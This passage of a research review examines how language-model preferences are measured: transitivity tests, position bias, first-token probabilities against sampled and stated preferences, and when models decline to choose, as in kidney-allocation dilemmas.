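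The reversed version was also Grok's only decisive set, and one of the three Grok sets that fitted a mixture. So a set of choices can pass every test for an orderly ranking even when the answers mostly follow position. This could easily happen if the researchers build the pairs from a fixed list. A model that always answers "1" will then rank the acts in the order of the list, with no cycles, and will rank them backwards when the order is reversed. Transitive choices are weak evidence of a preference until we know that the ranking stays the same when the order changes.

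### How pooling makes choices look orderly

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all six severity levels and both orders. Four of the five models, all except Llama 4, then fitted both a single weak ranking and a mixture. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages even though none of its 12 separate sets had passed.

For example, suppose p, q and r are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 in one order, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 in the other. A mixture requires p + q − r to lie between 0 and 1, but it is 1.3 in the first order and −0.3 in the second, so no mixture fits the choices in either order. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for all three, which a mixture can fit.

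If sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is another mixture. But averaging sets that each fit a single ranking can give probabilities that fit no single ranking. In an example from the paper, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 fit one ranking and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit another, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

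The four pooled rankings were also very similar. All of them put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in an earlier study. Wasson and colleagues call this similarity an artefact and say that the pooled rankings matched none of the separate sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their results show that GPT-5.2 gave its pooled ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders. The acts themselves may also partly explain the agreement between models, because human raters had judged the physical harms more serious than the disloyal acts at every level.

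Averaging over the two presentation orders is easier to defend than averaging over severity levels, because it cancels much of the position bias. Averaging over severity levels combines answers about different acts, so the result may not describe how the model judges any of them. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both at once, so we can't tell how much of the pooled ranking reflects a real preference that position bias had hidden. Averaging over only the two orders, separately at each severity level, would help to show this.

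### Why an earlier study found few violations

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found far more orderly choices. They had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between simple gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning 5 dollars or an 8 in 24 chance of winning 4.75. There were five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the numbers. For each combination of model, set and number format, they tested whether the choices fitted a single weak ranking and whether they fitted a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those were tests of the mixture. All 11 were in models trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

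| | Song and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gambles | Jokes, car dilemmas, populations, half-lives | Moral violations |
| Measurement | Sampled answers | Sampled answers, after reasoning in some models | First-token probabilities |
| Pooling in the main test | Both orders | Prompts and both orders | None |
| Question about a mixture | Is there evidence against it? | Does it predict better than one ranking with equal noise? | Does it fit exactly? |
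| Result | Rarely | Often | In 13 of 60 sets |

These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. A mixture can predict better than a single Bradley-Terry component and still not fit exactly. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted always satisfies the triangle inequality, so it could not exactly reproduce any set that fails it. Finding no strong evidence against a mixture is also a much weaker result than finding an exact fit, especially with only 20 answers per pair, as Song and colleagues had. A shortfall of a few percentage points can't be detected with so few answers, whereas even a shortfall of 0.01 can count when probabilities are read from the first token.

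Song and colleagues measured the evidence for transitivity with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. The alternative hypothesis allowed any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor below 0.316 counted as a violation, one above 3.16 as support, and anything between as inconclusive. The 589 tests without a violation therefore include some inconclusive results.

Pooling the two orders also made it easy for a model's choices to fit a mixture of rankings. A model that always answers "Gamble 1" looks evenly split on every pair after pooling. The Bayes factor for a single ranking would then be 1, which is inconclusive. For a mixture it would be nearly 20, because only about 5 percent of all possible choice probabilities for five gambles fit a mixture, and probabilities of one half are in the middle of that region. That would count as substantial evidence that the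 model draws from several rankings, even though it hasn't compared the gambles at all. This may partly explain why a mixture consistently fit the base models best, since they have had no training to follow instructions.

Differences between the models and questions probably matter too. A simple formula can rank gambles or portfolios, but there is no such formula for moral violations. None of the studies gave the same model both kinds of question under the same test, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the subject matter.

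### Drawing a ranking or having none

A chooser who draws a ranking at each choice can always compare any two options, though the answer changes, while a chooser who finds two options incomparable never has an answer for that pair. Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate the first case with a politician who tosses a coin every time he gives an opinion, and speaks as a committed republican or a committed socialist depending on the result. At any one moment he has firm views on every issue. Their example of the second case is a New Yorker who tosses a coin to choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. She has no view about which trip is better, even after the toss, and a dollar off the price of Paris wouldn't help her decide.

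A suitable mixture of rankings can produce exactly the same pattern of separate pairwise choices as incomparability. The difference should be easier to see in several related answers from the same run. If the model draws a ranking and keeps it for the whole run, its answers within that run can never form a cycle, even if the answers pooled across runs do. If it chooses the wetland over the library, it should also choose the wetland over anything it ranks below the library in that run. If the model has no ranking of the library and the wetland and chooses arbitrarily each time, its answer to one comparison need not predict its answer to the next.

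All three studies used a fresh prompt for each question, so none of them could check this. Such a check would also be hard to interpret, because the model's earlier answers would be in its context, and it may stay consistent with them even if its first choice was arbitrary.

A model that answers without reasoning also has no obvious point at which a ranking could be drawn. Qwen 2.5 14B answers directly, so nothing random happens before it starts to write its answer, yet the fit gave it an effective 4.48 rankings of half-lives. Those rankings can summarise how its probabilities differ across pairs and prompts, but the model can't be switching between them from one run to the next. If a model reasons first, the trace could determine which ranking it uses, and different traces might then consistently favour different options.

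## Do token probabilities, repeated samples and stated preferences agree?

Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated preferences usually agree on roughly how a model ranks its options, but much less on how strongly it favours one over another. A model can name the same option in nearly all of 300 runs, yet write out probabilities that are spread over dozens of options.

### Four ways to read a forced choice

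To find out how strongly a model favours the library over the wetland, a researcher can read the probability that the reply's first token is each option's label, or count the model's answers over repeated runs. The researcher can also ask the model for a verbalized preference, stated in words or numbers, such as a rating of each option out of ten or a distribution like "library 60 percent, wetland 40 percent".

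| Readout | What it assumes | Available for closed models? | Available for reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | The first token is the answer | Often only for the most likely tokens | After the reasoning, for one trace at a time |
| Frequency over repeated samples | Every reply is a readable choice, and the runs are independent | Yes | Yes, with a new trace each time |
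| Rating of each option | A number means the same thing in separate prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Written-out distribution | The numbers describe the model's own choices | Yes | Yes |

For a one-token answer, token probabilities should match the frequencies in repeated samples, and in practice they come close. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) compared ChatGPT's token probabilities for research quality scores with how often it gave each score, and found fairly small discrepancies for the most common predictions. But the probability of a score of three fell from 90 percent to 82 percent between two runs of the same prompt.

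For closed models, the token probabilities may be incomplete. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens. If one label isn't among them, a researcher can't calculate the logit gap. Some researchers avoid this problem by restricting the model to the listed labels, but that can hide how unlikely the labels were. Suppose 99.5 percent of the probability falls on words such as "I" or "Both", 0.3 percent on "A" and 0.2 percent on "B". When restricted to the labels, the model appears to favour "A" by 60 to 40, even though the two labels together had only 0.5 percent of the original probability.

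Counting answers has a similar weakness, because some replies aren't choices. Chawla and colleagues discarded every reply that didn't match one of the two labels, so a model that often said it couldn't choose would look the same as one that never did.

### When the first token is not an answer

The first token may be the start of a sentence rather than an option label. Suppose "A" stands for the wetland and "B" for the library, and the model begins, "A library serves more people, so I'd save it." The first token is counted as a choice of the wetland, although the model picked the library. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call this misinterpretation in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They also describe misalignment, in which the most likely first token isn't a label, as in "I believe the answer is A".

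Their remedy is to begin the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and read the next token. They tested eight open-weight models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. The gain in average accuracy ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The models hadn't changed, so the plain first-token readout had missed answers they could already give.

In some older models, the first-token probabilities often disagreed with the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues. They compared each model's most probable first-token label to the choice in its full written reply. The two differed up to 66 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and about 13 percent for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, which the first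 token didn't reveal. When the example in the prompt ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first token favoured "C" about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were more evenly distributed. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its text.

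Newer models still have this problem. Ahnert and colleagues had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how particular people would answer political surveys. They changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how well the answers agreed across versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the largest models, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for choices that the model wrote in a fixed format, and 0.76 for free-text answers that the model then classified itself. Opening the reply with "My answer is", a remedy that recovered correct answers in quizzes, raised first-token agreement only to 0.32.

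A high first-token probability can also reflect a model's style of opening a reply and have little to do with its final answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on mathematics problems, but it solved nearly as many problems when forced to begin with less likely tokens.

The first token of a reply also comes before any written reasoning, and that reasoning can change the preference. When Buchanan and Foster asked Qwen 3 8B to reason before choosing a portfolio, its fitted penalty for risk rose by about a quarter, though the effect was mixed across the four models they tested. On questions with correct answers, *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that full reasoning often reproduced the wrong answer a model had given without reasoning. The immediate answer may therefore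 be a good guide to the reasoned one, but we can't assume the same for choices between libraries and wetlands. Reading the token after the reasoning has problems too, since Ahnert and colleagues found that token-based methods were especially prone to invalid answers in reasoning models.

### One airport or thirty-five?

The largest gap between two readouts comes from a pilot experiment by Huang and colleagues on travel from Indianapolis. They asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times to name one destination. At temperature 1, it named Chicago O'Hare 97 percent of the time and Chicago Midway 3 percent. At temperature 0.2, it named O'Hare every time. They also gave the model a list of 300 US airports and had it write a probability for each place it might go. These written distributions covered 35 destinations at temperature 0.2 and 34 at temperature 1.

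Huang and colleagues attribute the 35 destinations to a single call, but the figure appears to be a total over 20 calls. Their main results for Indianapolis give 19 destinations for one call and 32 for 20 calls. Even 19 is far more than two, and at temperature 1 the written distributions were about as uncertain as an even choice among 19 airports.

They interpret the single choice as the model's best guess and the written distribution as its beliefs about all the outcomes. Those beliefs could be about how often the model itself would pick each airport or about how people travel.

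The prompt's wording favours the second reading. It told the model to answer as a traveller of a certain age and education, and asked for travel plans for the next 12 months based on that "demographic profile". A person who would choose Chicago for a single trip might also fly to Orlando and Denver during the year. The written distribution should therefore contain more destinations than the single choice, even if the model answers both questions perfectly.

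The two readouts may not conflict. The model gave its top destination an average probability of about 17 percent in its written distributions. If that destination was O'Hare, a model that always named the most likely option would say O'Hare every time. The count would then identify the top option but not its lead over the others, which the written distribution would show.

The written probabilities are also rough. Across nine models, only 40 percent of the distributions had a total between 0.95 and 1.05 before the researchers rescaled them. Researchers could better test whether a model can report the spread of its own answers by asking how often it would name each airport if it received the single-destination question 100 times. If it wrote 97 for O'Hare, its stated and sampled probabilities would agree.

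### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Other experiments confirm that a model can describe variation that its own answers don't show. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer "A" with 70 percent probability and "B" with 30 percent. It answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to "B". When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70 and 30. Repeating numbers from the prompt was easy, but it shows that the model had processed the instruction and still gave only the more likely answer.

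In another test, GPT-4o answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys as 100 different people, and separately wrote out the distribution of answers it expected from the public. The written distributions had an average error of 0.22 and the pooled answers 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the real survey and 1 is no overlap. In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57 percent of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time.

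This is good evidence that the model can accurately describe how Americans disagree, but it isn't evidence that a written distribution describes the model's own choices, which hardly varied. If a model writes that 60 percent would save the library and 40 percent the wetland, it may be estimating how people would vote rather than how often it would choose each option itself.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a model to predict how human annotators would split on tasks such as recognizing hate speech. The model either stated the probabilities in writing, or it answered ten times and the frequency of each label served as its probability. Across 120 settings, the written probabilities matched the real split more closely in over 90 percent of comparisons. But the prompt for written probabilities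 asked what proportion of annotators would apply a label, while the sampling prompt asked for the most likely label. A model that answered the sampling prompt perfectly would give the same label all ten times, even if the annotators were split 6 to 4. Sampling did better at predicting the majority's label, as we would expect.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models whose sampled answers matched human behaviour well also tended to write accurate distributions. One exception was Centaur-70B, a model built to simulate human behaviour, which came second on sampled answers and last on written distributions.

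Training seems to widen the gap between how well a model describes a distribution and how well it draws from it. In all three pairs of models that Jang and colleagues compared, the version trained to follow instructions was worse at drawing from a stated distribution than its base model. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive rounds of training. The size of a logit gap may therefore depend on the model's training as well as on the options.

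### Pairwise choices against rankings, prices and ratings

Repeated choices and stated preferences agree most closely in how they order options. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models from two providers, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Each model chose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 potential donation recipients, five times per pair, with the order balanced. It also ranked 36 of the recipients directly in one reply. For every model, the ordering from the pairwise choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or 0.92.

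The researchers then asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The models' answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their own pairwise preferences. When the models divided $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. Changing the format seems to have affected the results at least as much as changing the question from what the model prefers to what it recommends.

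As with the Thurstonian fits, easy pairs help keep these correlations high. If the scores roughly follow a joint bell curve, the two methods still order about 13 percent of pairs differently at a rank correlation of 0.91, or about 82 of the 630 pairs among 36 entities. Most of these are probably close pairs, where we would look for indecision. The researchers also repeated a question up to 100 times until they got a valid answer, so the rankings don't show which pairs a model first refused to compare.

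In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared amounts of money instead of orderings. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels, and asked for the most the user would pay for each item. Separately, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

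Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $350 for one that costs $290. The first flight is worth $100 more than its price and the second $60 more, so the second would have to become $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. A consistent model should give that $40 figure when asked directly. The table shows in how many of 48 comparisons each model's average answers failed this test.

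| Model | The two methods gave clearly different amounts | The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 |

Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers asked every question 15 times and counted only differences too large for noise to explain easily. Qwen's count was low probably because its answers varied so much that fewer of the differences were statistically clear, so the low count doesn't make it the most consistent model. No set of values fitted its answers about hotels well. The typical error was 45 percent of the price, the worst result of the six models.

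Incomparability could produce mismatches like these. If a chooser can't rank two hotels, there may be no exact price difference that makes them equal, only a range over which neither is better. A chooser asked for a single number might then pick different points in that range for different questions. But people also state different prices when the wording changes, and a short description of a user may not include enough information to determine the trade-off. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, so the results are weak evidence about their own.

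Ratings can disagree with pairwise choices even more. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that when models judged speech, their ratings of recordings correlated only weakly with their choices between the same recordings (0.14 for Gemini 3.1 and about 0.10 for another judge). Pairwise choices often revealed a preference that was faint or absent in the ratings. This may be partly because ratings are coarse. Two recordings can both score 4 out of 5 and still differ enough for the model to choose one reliably.

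It may also matter whether the prompt shows the options together. In the donation study, the prompts for both the pairs and the full ranking included more than one entity. A prompt for a rating or a maximum price covers one option at a time, so nothing in it keeps the scale the same from one question to the next.

### When two readouts conflict

Suppose the logit gap between the library and the wetland is near zero, but the model rates the library 9 out of 10 and the wetland 5. This mismatch can arise without incomparability. The first token may have begun a sentence instead of naming an option, or the model may favour the library only after writing about each option. The ratings may also reflect the model's prediction of what most people would say.

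In the opposite conflict, the model picks the library almost every time but rates both options 8. The rating scale may be too coarse to show a small preference, or the steady choice may be a habit. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to toss a coin, it answered "heads" 85 percent of the time, and when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls. For a one-token answer at temperature 1, 85 percent corresponds to a logit gap of about 1.7, more than four times the gap behind the 6-to-4 split. A large logit gap therefore doesn't prove that the model prefers the library to the wetland, since it could choose just as consistently without a preference.

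A model that can't rank the options might produce either conflict, because its answers could vary arbitrarily between formats. But all four readouts, including the logits, are numbers, so none has a value that means "neither better nor equal".

Before attributing a conflict to the model's preferences, a researcher should make the questions as similar as possible by using the same descriptions and orders, fixing the opening of the reply, allowing the same amount of reasoning, and asking about the model's own choice instead of what people would do. If the conflict disappears, the differences in measurement caused it. If it remains, the researcher can add the reading room to the library and repeat every readout. If the library's rating rises from 8 to 9 while the choice stays even, the model's ratings reflect the improvement, but flat logits could still explain why its choice barely changes.

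## What do models do when they may decline to choose?

What models do when they may decline depends heavily on the question. Some models decline almost every time and others almost never. The little evidence available suggests that they don't reliably decline on the pairs where their forced choices are close.

Three models could each split 6 to 4 between the library and the wetland when they have to pick one, but respond differently once the researcher adds the answers "they are equally good" and "I can't compare them". One might choose "equally good" eight times in ten, another might choose "can't compare" eight times in ten, and the third might keep splitting 6 to 4 between the library and the wetland.

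The two extra answers should be separate because sweetening should settle a tie but may not settle an incomparable pair. "It depends" is less clear than "equal" or "can't compare". It can mean that no further facts would help, or that the choice would be easy if the question said how many people use the library. "Flip a coin" is different again, because it is an action, and a chooser might want it out of indifference, indecision or a sense of fairness. (Some experiments with people let them postpone the choice instead.)

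### Often neutral about values, rarely about patients

*Mind the Gap* first asked 24 models about abstract values, such as whether privacy or security should generally take priority when the two conflict. A model could choose one of the two values or give either of two neutral answers: that they should have equal weight, or "It depends / I cannot decide". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "depends".

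The researchers then gave the models dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. The model families differed sharply on these. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still picked an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70 percent of the time.

Neutral answers about abstract values are weak evidence of incomparability. Someone who could rank every specific outcome might still answer "it depends" when asked whether privacy matters more than security. Neutral answers to the dilemmas are stronger evidence because the dilemmas are more specific, but "it depends" and "cannot decide" were a single option, so the two answers can't be separated. The models also ran at temperature zero, where an answer with a probability of 0.26 appears every time if each of the other three is slightly less likely.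 The prompts always listed "equal" third and "depends" fourth, so a habit of choosing the last option would look like neutrality.

Better evidence that the neutral answers carry information comes from their effect on the agreement between stated and revealed preferences. The researchers ranked 16 values twice, by how often a model favoured each one in the abstract questions (stated) and by the actions it chose in 3,000 dilemmas (revealed). With forced choices throughout, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and excluded them from the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced answers were close to arbitrary, although the longer list of options might also have changed the answers that remained.

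When models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A model that declines nearly every dilemma leaves too few choices to rank 16 values, so the low correlation doesn't show that stated and revealed preferences conflict.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Nine models were asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, with "Flip a coin" as a third option. The patients differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents. People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the 14 pairs of patients, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less than people.

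The researchers then replaced the coin with four other answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but models rarely declined to choose under any version.

Part of the explanation is that the models showed little indecision. When the two patients were the only options, people went against the majority choice 17 percent of the time, and the eight models with published figures did so 0.2 to 6 percent of the time. If a model picks the same patient in all 60 runs, there is no obvious reason for it to choose a coin flip.

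The conversation format probably mattered too. Each model answered all 14 questions in one conversation, with its earlier answers visible, and a model that has already picked a patient several times may keep doing so. Without this history, three models declined slightly more often. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, always chose the coin for one pair of patients who differed only in how much they drank.

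### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differed in almost every respect, including the models, the temperature and the way of declining. A later experiment helps show which differences matter. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), three of the four researchers behind the kidney study, again asked who should get a kidney. This time the patients were identical except that one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking but had since stopped. The third option was to decide randomly.

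Most of the 19 model configurations chose randomly in nearly every response. People gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history 67.6 percent of the time. Models that reasoned first did so 9.4 percent of the time, and models that didn't did so 24.7 percent of the time.

| | *Mind the Gap* | Dickerson and colleagues | *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Abstract values, then dilemmas for an AI system | Patients who differ in age, drinking or dependents | Patients who differ only in a past harmful habit |
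| Ways to decline | "Equal" or "depends / cannot decide" | "Flip a coin", or one of four other answers | "Decide randomly" |
| Models | 24, some of them small | Nine | 12, seven of them with and without reasoning |
| How often models declined | Often, but it varied by family | Rarely | Mostly |

So neither the medical setting nor the mention of chance stops models from declining. The result held when the researchers changed the third option to "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". They attribute the contrast with their earlier study to the patients, whose only remaining difference was one that models decline to act on. That seems right, although many of the models were also newer than those in the earlier study.

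The models in this experiment probably chose randomly because they considered it fairer, not because they were undecided. They held the patient with the harmful habit responsible for it about as strongly as people did. But they also rated it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. In most of their reasoning traces, models that held the patient highly responsible and still chose randomly acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Such a model may rank a lottery above giving the kidney to either patient. If so, it has a complete ranking of the three options and is choosing the one it ranks highest.

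The model family may also matter. Llama 4 Scout never chose randomly and nearly always picked the patient without the harmful habit, which fits the finding in *Mind the Gap* that Llama models tend to keep choosing.

### When "can't decide" is the correct answer

If a model declines to rank the library and the wetland, nobody has a correct answer to check its response against. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving models someone else's preferences and asking what followed from those preferences.

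In one task, a model was given a person's ranking of individual items and had to identify which of two bundles the person preferred. Suppose a resident ranks four projects in the order library, park, pool, museum. The library and pool together are better than the park and museum, because the library ranks above the park and the pool ranks above the museum. But we can't tell whether the library and museum are better than the park and pool, because the first bundle has the best and worst projects and the ranking doesn't show how much better each project is than the next.

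The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on bundles drawn from rankings of 50 items. Some rankings were complete, some left items out and some had ties. When one bundle was clearly better, the models were right every time, except for GPT-OSS, which was right 85 percent of the time on the rankings with missing items. When the rankings did not determine which bundle was better, the models said so between 0 and 20 percent of the time.

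The models nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item instead, even when the other bundle held 20 lower-ranked items. No model stated this rule as an assumption in more than 17 percent of its answers. Sampling noise doesn't explain the failure, because the two models with an adjustable temperature never recognised an open comparison in 60 attempts, either at temperature 1 or at temperature zero. Rewriting the ranking as a description of someone's favourite foods didn't help much either.

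GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS recognised the problem in roughly a third to a half of cases when the question concerned an item missing from the ranking. They almost never recognised it when all the items were present but the facts given were not enough to answer the question.

This matters for the 6-to-4 split because a model that lacks a preference can still choose the same option every time. For example, it could pick the bundle with the best item and break ties by the next-best item, which puts all possible bundles in a single order. A model that applied this rule without saying so would pass the tests for a single ranking, even on pairs where it had no other basis for a preference.

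Listing a neutral answer can help models recognise undecidable questions, but it can also lead them to choose that answer when the question is decidable. In another task, the models saw statements such as "a is preferred to b" and had to work out whether one item was preferred to another. A pair is decidable if a chain of statements connects the two items, and open if not. With 150 statements about 100 items and no neutral answer listed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised none of the open pairs, but it was right about every decidable pair tested, including those that needed a nine-step chain. With "not enough information to decide" listed as an option, Claude chose it for every open pair, but its accuracy on the nine-step pairs fell to 33 percent.

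If all of those new errors were wrong uses of the neutral option, and half of the pairs were open, only about 60 percent of Claude's "not enough information" answers would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors on either kind of pair in this format, so not every model has this problem.

A model's reports about its own options could be unreliable in both directions. A model that never reports being unable to compare the library and the wetland may be applying a rule it doesn't mention, while one that often does may be choosing that answer because it is listed. Working out what follows from another person's ranking is an imperfect parallel, because it is a logic problem that a model could get wrong while still describing its own dispositions accurately. But models fail to recognize that a ranking leaves a comparison open even when given all the relevant facts, so we can't assume that their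 self-reports are accurate.

### Do choices stay neutral when the stated preference is neutral?

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models that a simulated user had no preference about something and checked whether the models' choices reflected this.

In one example, the prompt describes a user who either likes or dislikes risk and "has no consistent leaning in color saturation". The model then has to pick a tangerine or a pewter phone case for that user. It need not pick each equally often, since a person who doesn't care about colour may still usually take the first case in the drawer. But the user's attitude to risk should not affect how often the model picks each case.

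The researchers tested five open-weight models in 477 simulated settings. When the prompt stated neutrality, changing an unrelated trait, such as attitude to risk, moved the choice probability by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7 to 76.3 percent of the settings, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference, such as for muted colours, this happened in at most 3.6 percent of the settings. The researchers call the difference the neutrality gap.

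The models had usually processed the neutral statement. In 515 of 800 tests on a separate set of questions, a model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90 percent accuracy and still changed its choices by more than the threshold. Adding an explicit "indifferent" option either left the shifts large or, in OLMo 2 32B, greatly weakened the effect of the risk preference on questions that were about risk.

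The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. When they blocked the model's access to the description of the user's main trait while it compared the options, the shifts shrank by 72 to 88 percent. A definite colour preference left the trait's influence in place but added a much stronger push towards one option. A neutral statement adds no such push, so even a loose association between risk and bright colours can decide the answer.

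This is a serious problem for anyone who uses models to simulate people in experiments, but it is less clear that the model is failing to be indifferent. If two phone cases are equally good, something has to break the tie, and an association with boldness does so as well as a coin flip would. A model that really treats the colours as equal should choose a slightly better pewter case whether or not the user likes risk. Ren and colleagues didn't test this, and the preferences they studied belonged to an assigned character.

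This result weakens the common inference that if a model chooses consistently when forced to choose, its report of indifference was false. A model can reliably choose tangerine for a user who likes risk, while accurately reporting that this user has no colour preference.

### Is declining only trained caution?

Developers train models to be careful with sensitive subjects, so a model might decline to choose because the question sounds risky, whatever it would otherwise favour. Some evidence supports this. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B abstained on 99.2 percent of one kind of question when the prompt mentioned a person's demographic group directly, but on at most 3.4 percent when the prompt disguised the same cue as a puzzle. Most of the other models almost never abstained in either version.

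*D2VBench* (2026), a test built on everyday dilemmas, examined 100 answers that matched none of the listed options. In 62 of them, the model passed the decision to a formal channel such as the police or the courts. The researchers interpret this as avoiding risk.

But a model may also avoid both options because it prefers something else. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to two-sided dilemmas. People and most of the fifteen models chose the compromise most often. A model that declines to choose between the library and the wetland may prefer a compromise, such as the town saving half of each.

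Training can also push models towards choosing. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that newer and larger models were more decisive about individual moral scenarios than older ones such as Llama 2 7B. The paper suggests that training on human ratings penalises non-committal answers. If so, the rarity of coin flips in the first kidney study could be due to training as much as the frequent refusals elsewhere are.

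*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* argues that random allocation is more than a product of this kind of training, because models rate the alternative as unfair and choose random allocation at least as often when they reason first. These findings are evidence against the choice being a simple reflex, but not against training as its source, since the same training also shaped the fairness ratings and the reasoning.

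All of a model's preferences come from some kind of training, so tracing a refusal to training doesn't settle what it means. That depends on whether the model declines because of how the two options compare or because of something else in the prompt.

Training can change how often a model declines without teaching it when to decline. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. The models never used the coin before training and used it often afterwards. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models couldn't know which person they were predicting. Even so, how often a model declines is weak evidence of whether it declines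 on the right pairs.

### Checking refusals against choices on the same pairs

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested refusals this way on factual questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain and used the token probabilities to measure confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

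The earlier confidence predicted when a model would abstain, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the alternatives the researchers tested, such as the question's topic. They also altered the internal activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. Raising confidence made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more. The prompt encouraged caution by telling models it was "better to be safe than sorry", but it did so for every question, so that instruction can't explain why a model abstained on some and not others. The researchers left out of the analysis one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained only 4 percent of the time.

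A similar check would work for preferences. The researcher would first make the model choose between the library and the wetland in both orders, and measure the logit gap with any position bias removed. The researcher would then offer "equal", "can't compare" and "need more information" as separate answers, in shuffled positions. Finally, the researcher would add the reading room and repeat both steps.

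| Why the model declines | Logit gap in the forced choice | After a small improvement to one option |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equally good | Near zero | It stops declining and picks the improved option |
| It can't rank the options | Often near zero | It may keep declining, and the gap barely moves |
| The subject triggers caution | Any size | It keeps declining, but the gap moves about as much as on other subjects |

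A small logit gap on the pairs a model declined would be evidence that it wasn't declining only out of caution, but we would still need the sweetening step to tell a tie from incomparability.

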